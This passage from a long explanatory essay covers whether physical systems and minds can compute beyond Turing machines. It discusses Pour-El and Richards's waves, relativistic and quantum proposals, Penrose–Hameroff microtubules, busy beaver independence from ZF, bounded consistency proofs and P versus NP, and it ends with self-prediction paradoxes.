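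Ketland (2000), in *Re: non-computable waves*, reports a similar result by Pour-El and Richards themselves, that computable data always lead to a computable solution if the accuracy of both is measured by energy. A wave's energy depends on its slopes, so the initial wave in their example is not computable by this standard. Ketland adds that the heat equation keeps computable data computable even when accuracy is measured by temperature alone.

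Energy seems the better standard physically. Two starting waves whose heights differ by less than a millionth everywhere can have very different slopes and so produce very different heights at the centre. An experimenter who controlled only the starting heights could not predict the height there, even if no uncomputable numbers were involved.

In *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Weihrauch (2000) considered whether anyone could use Pour-El and Richards's wave to build a computer that can compute things a Turing machine can't. Preparing the wave exactly would mean getting infinitely many properties right, and measurement can guarantee only finitely many. An experimenter could instead prepare a series of waves with increasingly accurate heights, but the results would not generally converge. They would converge if the slopes also became more accurate, but the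 experimenter would then need a list of the correct slopes, which no program can produce.

At least some of quantum mechanics is also computable by this standard. Weihrauch mentions Ning Zhong's proof that a program can compute the later state of a single particle from its starting state and the force acting on it. Current research is more about speed. In *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions*, Bacho, Selivanova and Ziegler (2026) show that if a wave is represented by the strengths of its component frequencies, quickly computable data give quickly computable solutions to the wave equation. If the program must instead give the wave's height at individual points, the problem can be as hard as some counting problems that probably have no fast solution.

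### Gandy's challenge

Gandy's *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines to Calculate Non-Computable Functions* (1993), a manuscript published after his death, extends this criticism to every machine that works with continuous quantities. Suppose someone wants a machine to determine which of the first 1,000 programs halt. Gandy claims that nobody can design the machine without knowing an upper limit on how long the halting programs take. But anyone who knows that limit can run all the programs for that long on an ordinary computer and see which have halted.

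Gandy's reason is that such machines need extreme precision. In one of his examples, a circuit measures the slope of an electric current. The slope is positive at time 2^(−j) if program j halts, and zero otherwise. If the program halts after v steps, the slope is positive only for a period of around 2^(−v). For a program that halts after 1,000 steps, the clock would have to be accurate to about one part in 10^301. An engineer who doesn't know v doesn't know how accurate the clock must be. An amplifier wouldn't help, because the engineer wouldn't know how much to amplify.

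Ordinary computers are also limited, but Gandy distinguishes them from the proposed analogue machines. If a program provably solves a problem, one can calculate how much time and memory it will need for the first 1,000 cases. There is no such calculation for the analogue machines. He offered his claim as a challenge and did not think it could be proved without restricting what counts as an analogue machine.

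A physical object could also have the answers to the halting problem built into it. Ziegler's *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) describes a solid comb with infinitely many teeth, each narrower than the last, in which tooth n is missing if program n never halts. Poking a wedge into the comb where tooth n would be would show whether program n halts. Real matter consists of atoms, so no such comb can exist, but classical mechanics with perfectly solid bodies does not rule it out. Even there, nobody could make the comb without first solving the halting problem. Someone would have to find one by luck, and could not check all its teeth.

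### A computer outside a black hole

Other proposals rely on general relativity, in which clocks in different places can run at very different rates. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, one traveller's endless future lies entirely in the past of an event that another traveller reaches after a finite time. Pitowsky and the logician István Németi independently proposed using this for computation. Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, is true. The mathematician sets off on a journey while his students, and then their students, check one case after another for ever.

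Németi and his colleagues use a huge, slowly rotating black hole. A computer stays outside, and an observer falls in with a second machine.

1. The observer's machine writes "never halts" and sends the computer outside the program in question.
2. The computer runs the program, for ever if necessary.
3. If the program halts, the computer sends a signal into the black hole. Otherwise it sends nothing.
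4. If the signal arrives, the observer's machine changes its answer to "halts".
5. After a finite time on the observer's clock, perhaps an hour, the whole future of the computer outside is in the observer's past. If no signal has come, none ever will, and the answer is correct.

John Earman and John Norton objected that the signals might destroy the observer, because light from an endless future would reach him in a finite time with its energy enormously increased. Németi's group has proposed ways around this. Most physicists also expect the inner region of a real rotating black hole to be unstable, so the part of the solution the machine depends on may not exist.

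If the program never halts, the computer also needs unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter and energy. This conflicts with the limits on information that many physicists expect from a theory of quantum gravity. Németi and Gyula Dávid have proposed a solution to this too, but it remains controversial.

Copeland and Shagrir treat the machine, if it is physically possible, as a counterexample to the bold thesis. The machine is harder to count as a counterexample to a thesis about finite systems, because its computer has to grow without limit. In any case, a brain does not have an endless computation in its past.

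### Randomness

Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that an infinite random sequence is uncomputable. If a program could print the sequence, a gambler with a copy of the program could win every bet on the next digit, so the sequence would not be random. A universe that can produce random digits forever can therefore produce a sequence that no Turing machine can reproduce digit by digit.

Quantum measurements are the most likely source of such digits. In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) built a generator from a superconducting circuit with three energy levels and measured it about 312,500 times a second. By a version of the Kochen–Specker theorem, some measurements on a three-level system have no result fixed in advance, assuming that a fixed result would not depend on what else is measured at the same time. They also assume that if repeated measurements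 produced a computable sequence, the results must have been fixed in advance. It follows that an endless run of the generator would give an uncomputable sequence. This conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, though that assumption fits the usual view that quantum results are random.

Agüero Trejo and colleagues point out that no statistical test can detect whether a sequence is computable. Changing finitely many digits doesn't affect whether a sequence is computable. A simple program can also print 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on without end, and in the long run every pattern of digits of a given length is equally common in its output.

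Agüero Trejo and colleagues nevertheless looked for an effect by using random digits to test whether numbers are prime. The test can pass a number that is not prime if the choice of digits is unlucky. In strings of about 4.3 billion digits, the number 9 passed 536 times on average with the quantum generator, compared with 266 and 260 times with two ordinary programs. They report a p-value of 0.0047, just under their threshold of 0.005, and conclude that they have shown uncomputability experimentally.

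A more ordinary explanation is an imbalance between 0s and 1s. For the number 9, the test reads binary digits in threes, and the unlucky triples are 000 and 111, which any imbalance makes more common. The number 9 passes only after about a dozen unlucky triples in a row, so a split of about 57% to 43% would be enough to double the count. An imbalance would not be surprising, because the circuit typically misread its three levels about 5%, 12% and 22% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of uncomputability, although the sequence may well be uncomputable if quantum theory is right.

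A program supplied with random digits can reproduce the statistics of a random process without reproducing its exact sequence of outcomes. Dowek describes such a program as a computable function of two inputs, the starting state and an index that stands for chance. Different values of the index give the different possible outcomes. He requires that the program predict no more than the physical law does.

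By Deutsch's standard, a program models a quantum process if it gives the right probabilities. Quantum theory gives only probabilities, so such a program omits nothing that the theory contains.

Random digits also don't give a machine the abilities that Lucas and Penrose attribute to mathematicians. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that an ordinary Turing machine can compute every function that a machine with a fair coin can reliably compute. If a brain can reliably compute more than a Turing machine can, that ability must come from something other than chance.

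### Penrose and Hameroff on microtubules

Penrose agrees that randomness would not be enough, and he looks for the extra ingredient in gravity. In standard quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition of two places until a measurement finds it in one of them. Penrose proposes that superpositions of different arrangements of mass collapse by themselves after a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is a measure of the gravitational difference between the arrangements. A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires an E of about 4 × 10^(−33) joules. Larger masses and wider separations give a larger E and a faster collapse, which would explain why nobody sees a chair in two places.

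In the 1990s Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff applied this to microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that support cells and serve as tracks for transport inside them. They hold that the proteins in a neuron's microtubules enter a shared superposition, which lasts until it collapses as Penrose describes. They propose that each collapse is a moment of conscious experience and affects how the neuron fires, and that its outcome is neither random nor computable.

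Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the superpositions last long enough. A superposition loses its quantum character when surrounding molecules interact with it, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this takes about 10^(−13) seconds in a microtubule, whereas neurons work on scales of a thousandth to a tenth of a second. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not analysed the superpositions their theory describes. They estimated 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) seconds, still at least 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. They suggested that the cell's structure might shield the microtubules and make the superpositions last longer.

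Physicists have also tested the collapse. In Lajos Diósi's version, collapse constantly jolts charged particles, which makes them give off a little radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues searched for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under about 1,400 metres of rock in Italy. Their results, published in 2021, implied that a length in the theory must be at least 0.54 × 10^(−10) metres, about ten times the value that Penrose's reasoning gives for germanium. This rules out the simplest version of the theory. Penrose has not given equations for how the collapse unfolds, so versions without the radiation are still possible.

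Experiments on microtubules have encouraged Hameroff somewhat. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from absorbed light spreads about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, and that two anaesthetics reduce this distance. But the energy lasts only billionths of a second. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia, but not necessarily a quantum one, because the drug could also act by changing how materials move inside neurons.

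None of these experiments tests whether collapse is uncomputable. Penrose's collapse time, ħ/E, can be calculated, and a program supplied with random digits could simulate collapse with the usual quantum probabilities. Even if experimenters found lasting superpositions in microtubules and confirmed Penrose's collapse times, they would still have no evidence that the outcomes follow an uncomputable rule. So far, his main reason for believing in such a rule is his argument from Gödel's theorem.

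Penrose suggested that quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, might grow in an uncomputable way, and that something similar might happen in neurons. Gandy examined how such growth might work. Some finite sets of tiles can cover an infinite floor, but only in patterns that no program can produce. Trial and error could find such a pattern by laying tiles, getting stuck and going back, but no program could calculate how large a mistaken patch might grow before it had to be undone. Gandy concluded that ordinary physical steps cannot produce this kind of growth, and that Penrose's theory of gravity would need to have uncomputability built into it. Penrose has not yet supplied such a law.

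### What could count as evidence

Even if an uncomputable process exists, no list of observations could prove it, because for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Suppose explorers found Ziegler's comb, and its first million teeth matched the right answer for every program whose answer was known. A program containing a table of a million entries could produce the same answers.

As with Deutsch's imaginary halting device, a single wrong answer could refute the claim that the comb decides halting. But no observation at any finite time can confirm that a program runs for ever. The evidence for the claim would be a long series of successes with no failures, much like the evidence for a law of physics.

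The case for an uncomputable process would therefore have to come from a theory that had passed many tests where physicists could calculate its predictions, explained some things better than any computable rival, and implied uncomputable behaviour elsewhere. Robert Geroch and James Hartle argued in 1986 that physicists might have to accept such a theory of quantum gravity, and that this should trouble them no more than unsolvable problems trouble mathematicians. Some approaches to quantum gravity involve undecidable conditions, but Ziegler notes that these theories are still preliminary.

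The claim that all physics is computable goes beyond the evidence in the same way. Any finite set of measurements that fits a computable law also fits uncomputable ones, such as a law that agrees with the computable one until next year and then follows the digits of S. Physicists reject this law because it is arbitrary, even though their measurements don't contradict it.

Ziegler compares the claim that nature cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot with the impossibility of perpetual motion. The impossibility of perpetual motion began as a record of failed attempts, and physicists later made it a law. Similarly, all attempts to solve the halting problem with a physical device have failed, and physicists have simulated a great many systems. Ziegler recommends that anyone who makes a claim about what nature can compute name the physical theory it is about. Nobody has found an uncomputable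 process in the chemistry and electricity of neurons as current theories describe them, and physicists have tested those theories much more thoroughly than any theory that predicts an uncomputable process.

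## What remains of incompleteness in a finite system

Even if neurons obey computable laws, Gödel's theorems might seem to limit what anyone can calculate or prove about a brain. The usual reply is that the theorems concern infinite things, and a brain is finite.

An informal version of this reply represents the world's history as a table of 0s and 1s. Each column describes one instant, and each digit answers a yes-or-no question about that instant. The laws of physics act like logic gates that turn each column into the next, so anyone with the first column and the gates could fill in the rest. Every question about a finite system that follows finite rules for a finite number of steps therefore seems to have a provable answer.

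No consistent formal system whose axioms a program can list proves every truth about the whole numbers. This is compatible with a table that fully describes a finite system, because the theorem depends on there being infinitely many whole numbers, and the table has only finitely many columns.

### Checking every case

Suppose the only numbers were the twelve hours on a clock, 0 to 11, with 11 + 1 = 0. Twelve facts give the successor of each number, 144 give the sums and 144 the products. If the axioms are these 300 facts, plus the statements that the twelve numbers are all different and that there are no others, the formal system is consistent and complete. We can settle whether every number x has a partner y such that x × y = 1 by trying every pair. The multiples of 2 are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so 2 has no partner and the answer is no.

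This works for any finite structure, because a statement about "every" object or "some" object becomes a finite list of cases. A statement with k variables about N objects has at most N^k cases.

Gödel's theorem does not apply to clock arithmetic, because the theorem requires Robinson arithmetic, in which zero is not a successor and different numbers have different successors. On the clock, zero is the successor of 11. Every finite structure breaks at least one of these two axioms, because together they imply that the successors starting from zero never repeat, which requires infinitely many numbers.

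### Machines with limited memory

Halting becomes decidable in the same way. A computer with n bits of memory, counting everything in it that can change, has at most 2^n states. If it has no input and no randomness, its present state determines the next one. After 2^n steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever.

A machine with three bits, for example, has eight states, which we can number 0 to 7. Suppose each step replaces the state x with the remainder when 3x + 1 is divided by 8. Starting from 0, the machine goes to 1, 4, 5 and back to 0, then repeats this cycle forever, so it never reaches 7. The question "will it ever reach 7?" has no time limit, but four steps are enough to answer it.

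Ten bits allow 1,024 states, which a laptop can run through almost instantly. Three hundred bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer taking 10^18 steps a second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds to run through them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Memory is less of a problem, because a loop can be detected without storing a list of the states visited. If the machine loops, two copies of it, one running twice as fast as the other, will eventually be in the same state at the same time.

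These questions remain decidable when the machine takes inputs or random steps. A program can determine whether any series of inputs brings the machine to a given state by searching the states it can reach, of which there are at most 2^n. If the random steps have probabilities that are exact fractions, a program can find the probability that the machine ever reaches a given state by solving a finite set of linear equations.

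### How finite is a brain?

The most general reason for calling a mind finite comes from physics. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of radius R with total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. His reasoning was that if an object could hold more, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kg and would fit into a sphere with a radius of about 6.7 cm. Its energy, mass included, is about 1.3 × 10^17 joules, so the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

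The bound assumes that the whole system fits inside the sphere and that gravity within the region is weak, as it is in a brain. Nobody has tested the bound directly. Horacio Casini proved a version of it within quantum field theory in 2008, but that result still depends on the theory.

The bound is also far above anything a brain could use, since nearly all the energy in the formula comes from the mass of the brain's atomic nuclei. The entropy of 1.5 kg of water at room temperature corresponds to about 6 × 10^26 bits. At a few bits per synapse, the strengths of the brain's several hundred trillion synapses would take about 10^15 bits to describe. Any of these figures would make the brain a finite-state system, but one with too many states for anyone to go through one by one.

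A person with a notebook can store more than their brain alone can. Turing gave his machines finitely many internal conditions because "human memory is necessarily limited", but he also gave them an unlimited tape, which stands for the paper. Someone with unlimited paper is therefore not a finite-state system, and the halting problem applies to them in full. Real paper is limited, however. If dark energy keeps its present strength, many cosmologists expect that everything within any one observer's reach can store at most around 10^122 bits.

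A second gap in the finite-state argument is that a system with only a few distinguishable states can still involve a quantity with endless digits. *More on Intractability of Thermalization* (Matsumoto, 2025) gives the example of a quantum system with just two energy levels that starts in an equal combination of the two. If the difference between the levels is Δ, the probability of finding the system in its starting state at time t is cos²(Δt/2ħ). This probability is always 1 if Δ is exactly zero, but for any other Δ, however small, it oscillates with a long-run average of 1/2.

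As with the function that jumps at 0, no program can always tell from approximations whether Δ is exactly zero, so none can compute the long-run average in every case. But the average over the next century can be computed to any accuracy. The undecidability arises only when Δ has endless digits and the average is taken over endless time. Matsumoto's own results avoid this problem by assuming a computable minimum for the difference between any two distinct levels.

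### Endlessly many finite things

These examples support the claim that a system with finitely many states and an exact finite description has no undecidable questions. It does not follow that Gödel's theorems are about infinite objects.

Standard set theory has an axiom that an infinite set exists. Replacing it with an axiom that every set is finite gives a theory about as strong as Peano arithmetic, since finite sets can encode numbers and numbers can encode finite sets. Gödel's theorems apply to this theory even though its axioms rule out infinite sets. There are still infinitely many finite sets, so some statements about all of them can't be confirmed by a finite search.

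A Turing machine also has used only a finite amount of tape at any point, since after t steps it has visited at most t + 1 squares. Incompleteness requires a question with no limit set in advance, and a short text can state one.

### Small machines that set theory cannot settle

The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, shows how short the text can be. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols run forever when started on a blank tape. Among those that halt, the one that takes the most steps is the busy beaver, and BB(n) is its number of steps. BB(2) is 6, BB(3) is 21, BB(4) is 107 and BB(5) is 47,176,870.

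The method for finding BB(n) is simple in principle (Quanta Magazine, 2025). It involves running every machine with n conditions, discarding those that will never halt, and recording how long the others take. The longest of these times is BB(n). Many of the machines that never halt fall into a loop, which shows that they will run forever. A machine with limited memory that never halts always loops eventually, but one with unlimited tape may keep entering new states, so its failure to halt has to be proved another way. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because a machine with n conditions that is still running after BB(n) steps will never stop.

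A machine can be programmed to go through every possible proof in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If ZF proves only truths, it cannot prove that the machine halts either. Adding the axiom of choice, which many mathematicians include in the standard axioms, does not change this.

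BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known Turing machines whose halting ZF cannot settle. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson found the first in 2016, with 7,910 states. Andrew Wade had reduced the number to 432 by August 2025. Four new records followed within eleven days in October 2026, some of them found with the help of AI systems. The last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states. Its 430-entry instruction table would fit into about half a kilobyte. Existing proofs about machines with up to five states use only methods available in ZF. Aaronson has conjectured that there is a 20-state machine whose halting ZF cannot settle, and a 10-state machine whose halting Peano arithmetic cannot settle.

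If the machine's tape is limited, ZF can in principle prove whether it halts, because the machine has only finitely many overall states. With 1,000 squares of tape, a machine with 215 conditions has at most 215 × 1,000 × 2^1,000 of them, or about 2 × 10^306. For any given number of steps, such as a million, ZF can also prove that the machine with unlimited tape has not halted by then, but it cannot prove that the machine never halts.

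The wiki also reports Oscar Cunningham's observation that Peano arithmetic, with the true value of BB(215) added as an axiom, can prove that ZF is consistent. The proof only has to follow the machine for that many steps and show that it is still running. So there is a specific whole number of steps after which the machine, if still running, will never halt, but ZF cannot prove what that number is.

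### Predicting a program that has a deadline

Setting a limit makes a question decidable, but answering it may still take a lot of computation. To find out whether a program halts within t steps, one can run it for t steps. No method is always much faster, which can be proved by adapting the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program p, n symbols long, and determines within 2^n steps whether p would halt within 2^n steps when given its own text as input. Let D be a copy of H altered to loop forever instead of answering "yes" and to halt instead of answering "no".

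Suppose D runs on its own text. If H outputs "yes" for D, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H outputs "no", D halts as quickly as H produces its output, which is within 2^n steps, so H is wrong again. A correct H must therefore take more than 2^n steps on some program.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind in 1965, the time hierarchy theorem. It states that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. The theorem does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

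The theorem guarantees only that a given predictor has no shortcut for some programs. Other programs can be easy to predict. Nobody needs to run a program that counts to a trillion to know that it will stop, and a table of answers could cover any fixed list of programs. Wolfram's claim that many physical systems are computationally irreducible is similar to the theorem but goes beyond it, because he thinks that ordinary systems in nature often have no shortcut.

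### Bounded proofs and the P versus NP question

Other undecidable problems become decidable but apparently hard when limited. How hard they are often depends on whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in such a time.

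The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form about 10^2,228 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Problems like this are NP-complete, meaning that a fast solution to any of them would give a fast solution to every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast solution exists, which would mean P ≠ NP, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it.

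Finding proofs is one such problem. Church and Turing showed that no program can solve Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem, which is to determine, for every formula, whether it has a proof in pure logic. A program can determine whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many strings to check, but this problem is NP-complete.

Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Buss (2021) quotes at length in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. He considered a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length n, and asked how the time needed by the best possible machine would grow with n. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point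 in thinking further about the problem. Gödel thought such slow growth was entirely possible, and pointed out that some other finite problems had turned out to have methods far faster than trial and error.

Buss doubts that any quick method can reliably tell whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. He argues from experience that discovering mathematical truths is hard for people and computers, even when they work together, and that some of the hard parts amount to answering this question. Buss and others can prove only a much weaker limit, that the time needed must grow at least in proportion to the proof length n. Gödel had already stated this limit in his letter.

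NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he did not foresee that AI models would find the proofs of his theorems as well as fill in the details. The models do this without a method that is fast for every formula, and he asks what practical use P = NP would now have apart from breaking codes.

Matsumoto gives a physical example, a row of identical particles in which each interacts only with its neighbours and all but one start in the same state. The question is whether the average of some measurable property, over the whole row and all future time, settles near one value or another. Matsumoto designed the interactions so that the row carries out a computation, and the average depends on whether that computation halts. For an infinitely long row, the question is undecidable.

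The problem is decidable for a finite row, and its difficulty depends on how long the row is relative to the problem's description. If the row's length is at most a fixed power of the description's length, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length. If the row can be exponentially longer than the description, a related version in which all the particles start in the same state is EXPSPACE-complete. Any program that solves this version provably needs exponentially growing memory in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP.

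### No contradiction in n symbols

Gödel's second theorem also has a bounded version. A consistent system T that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But for any particular n, T can prove that no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from its axioms. The simplest proof lists every string of up to n symbols and checks each one. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and n = 100, there are more than 10^130 strings. Is there a shorter proof?

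Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, in a consistent and sufficiently strong theory T, any proof that T has no contradiction derivable in n or fewer symbols must have at least about n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed number above zero that depends on T. Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017) that the argument adapts Gödel's.

1. Let n be a trillion. Construct a sentence φ that is true if and only if φ has no proof in T of 1,000 symbols or fewer.
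2. Suppose φ did have such a proof. T could check it by calculation and so prove that φ is false. Suppose that this takes at most the cube of the original length, or a billion symbols. Together, the two proofs would be a contradiction in T of just over a billion symbols.
3. T is consistent, so φ is true, and any proof of φ has more than 1,000 symbols.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It can therefore derive φ from "no contradiction in T has a trillion symbols or fewer". Suppose that this takes 200 symbols.
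5. If T could prove the statement about a trillion symbols in 800 symbols or fewer, it could prove φ in 1,000 or fewer, which contradicts step 3.

Friedman asked whether proofs of a length polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, would be enough. In 1986 the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that they are, for Peano arithmetic, ZF and many other systems. Tarski proved that no formula in a system can define truth for all the system's sentences, but a formula can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of at most n symbols, so T can prove that each line of such a proof is true, and therefore that the last line isn't 0 = 1. Pudlák later showed that, under a suitable formalisation, T's shortest proof that no contradiction can be derived within n symbols has length between n/(log n)² and n, up to constant factors.

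For practical lengths, this seems a rather small remnant of Gödel's theorem, since a system that cannot prove its own consistency outright can still prove, with a proof of modest length, that it has no contradiction up to that length. But Buss notes that n can be a huge number with a short definition, and then the proof is no longer of modest length. Let n be 10 to the power 10^100. The statement that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction within n symbols fits on a line or two. Even if ε is only 1/4, every proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least about 10 to the power 2.5 × 10^99 symbols. Peano arithmetic can prove this bounded statement, but nobody will ever see the proof.

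In ZF the same statement has a short proof. ZF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, and the case of n follows in one more step. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system could shorten proofs by more than any computable amount, and later logicians, including Buss, proved versions of this. Adding axioms can therefore shorten long proofs of bounded statements, much as it can make unprovable unbounded statements provable.

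For strong systems, logicians can prove these lower limits only for artificial statements of this kind, as Pudlák pointed out in his handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998). Nobody can yet show that an ordinary theorem with a long proof, such as the four-colour theorem, has no short one in ZF.

### One system checking a stronger one

Suppose Peano arithmetic has to prove, for each n, that ZF has no contradiction within n symbols. Pudlák's method does not help here, because it needs the truth definitions to make ZF's axioms true, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they do. A proof could check every string of up to n symbols, but its length would grow exponentially with n. Pudlák conjectures that for every system S there is a stronger system T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of S's shortest proofs that T has no contradiction within n symbols. It may be enough that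 T proves S consistent, as ZF does for Peano arithmetic.

He regards this as the more faithful finite counterpart of Gödel's result. A system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little anyway, because anyone who doubted the system would doubt the proof. He thinks the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no single system can prove the consistency of all the others.

Proving the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that P ≠ NP. NP ≠ coNP means that there is not always short, checkable evidence that a solution does *not* exist, for instance that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. If there always were, somebody could design a single system that accepted every true statement of the form "T has no contradiction within n symbols" when given the evidence for it. That system would have proofs of polynomial length for every T, and the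 conjecture would be false.

A theory can sometimes have short proofs that a slightly stronger theory T has no short contradiction. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, Freund and Pakhomov (2017) add to Peano arithmetic a weakened statement of its own consistency. Peano arithmetic consists of layers with increasingly strong forms of induction, and the weakened statement asserts a layer's consistency only if the calculation of a certain enormous number, different for each layer, terminates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement, so the enlarged system is stronger. Yet Peano arithmetic has proofs, of length polynomial in n, that the enlarged system has no contradiction within n symbols. Freund and Pakhomov also show that their method fails for the ordinary consistency statement, so it does not refute Pudlák's conjecture.

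### A hypothesis that turned out to be false

Pudlák's 2017 paper mentions the exponential time hypothesis as one of the assumptions that researchers used when P ≠ NP was too weak for their purposes. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them, such as "x or y or not z". It is the assumption that the time any program needs to solve 3-SAT grows at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

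OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method takes time of about 2 to the power n × (log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero very slowly. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables. Fortnow expects the method will never beat the programs people already use. The method also takes much longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

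Several limits on finite systems have been proved without assuming P ≠ NP or Pudlák's conjecture. These include the time hierarchy theorem, Friedman and Pudlák's bounds on the length of proofs of a system's own consistency up to n symbols, and the memory needed for EXPSPACE-complete problems. By contrast, if P = NP, then finding proofs of at most n symbols is easy in principle, and Pudlák's conjecture is false.

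### A brain's next second and all its possible futures

A simulator of a brain takes a state, a record of the input and a length of time, and computes a later state. Gödel's theorems do not prevent this, because the question is bounded, rather than because the mind is finite. The machine with 215 conditions is much smaller than a mind, yet ZF cannot settle what it will do, because the question about it has no time limit. A program could also compute the next second of a finite part of an infinite system, if influences travelled at a limited speed.

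The computation needed to simulate the next second of brain activity depends on how much detail matters. For 86 billion simple leaky neurons and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it takes about 9 × 10^14 neuron updates, plus the work of passing signals between neurons. The largest computers can manage that, but simulating every molecule would be far beyond them.

Questions about everything a person might do are different. Suppose we want to know whether any conversation could persuade a particular woman to give up her religion. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^4,000 strings of 1,000 words. A program could in principle try each one on a fresh copy of the simulation of her, so the question is decidable, but no computer could finish the search. If the simulation has finitely many states, the question is decidable even without a limit on the length of the conversation.

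The woman may have said what would change her mind, or a psychologist might find a simple rule that predicts it. Hardness results don't rule out such a shortcut for any particular person. On–off neurons can act as logic gates, so a network of them can run any program that fits into its memory. Deciding whether an arbitrary network will ever reach a given state is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program with limited memory will halt, which is PSPACE-complete. But real brains are not arbitrary networks, and much of what people do is easy to predict.

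The limits on proof also apply to her own mathematics. If she accepted only the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and the exponent in Friedman's bound were 1/4, any proof she could give that those axioms yield no contradiction within 10^40 symbols would have at least about 10 billion symbols. She could not live long enough to write it out, because at one symbol a second for eighty years she would write about 2.5 billion. With the axioms of ZF as well, either she or a program could prove the same statement with an argument short enough for a textbook.

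## Whether a finite mind can predict itself

The limits on finite systems described so far depend on size, as when a proof has too many symbols or a search has too many states. Another limit on prediction applies even to a device that handles a single bit, and infinitely fast computers would not remove it.

To predict her whole future, a person would have to hold a complete copy of herself, run it faster than she lives, and read the result without changing the future it predicts. Only the third requirement is unrelated to memory or speed.

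### A device that does the opposite

Suppose a box with a lamp scans a card at noon. If the card says ON, the box turns the lamp off, and if it says OFF, the box turns the lamp on. A forecaster who knows the circuit perfectly has to write on the card whether the lamp will be on or off. She will be wrong whichever word she writes, even though the box is finite, deterministic and easy to understand. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same trick, but this example doesn't need unlimited memory.

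The forecaster lacks no information. Once she has written ON, she knows that the lamp will be off, and she can write OFF in her notebook, where the box can't scan it, or on a card that arrives after noon. Only forecasts that the box scans before it acts must fail.

In 1950, Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future even if it obeys classical physics. One obstacle he described is physical, since receiving information about its own state changes the machine's state. According to Takács, Popper also derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's theorem. The box shows that a limit of this kind doesn't require Gödel's theorem or any arithmetic.

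The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish determinism from what they call embedded predictability, which holds if some system inside the universe can predict everything that will happen in it. Popper made a similar distinction, and his argument counts only against embedded predictability. The box is deterministic, because its circuit and the card together fix what the lamp does. The box doesn't support Takács's conclusion that an omniscient predictor cannot exist even in a Platonic sense, because a predictor outside the universe would never have to show the box a card.

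### Porridge or prunes

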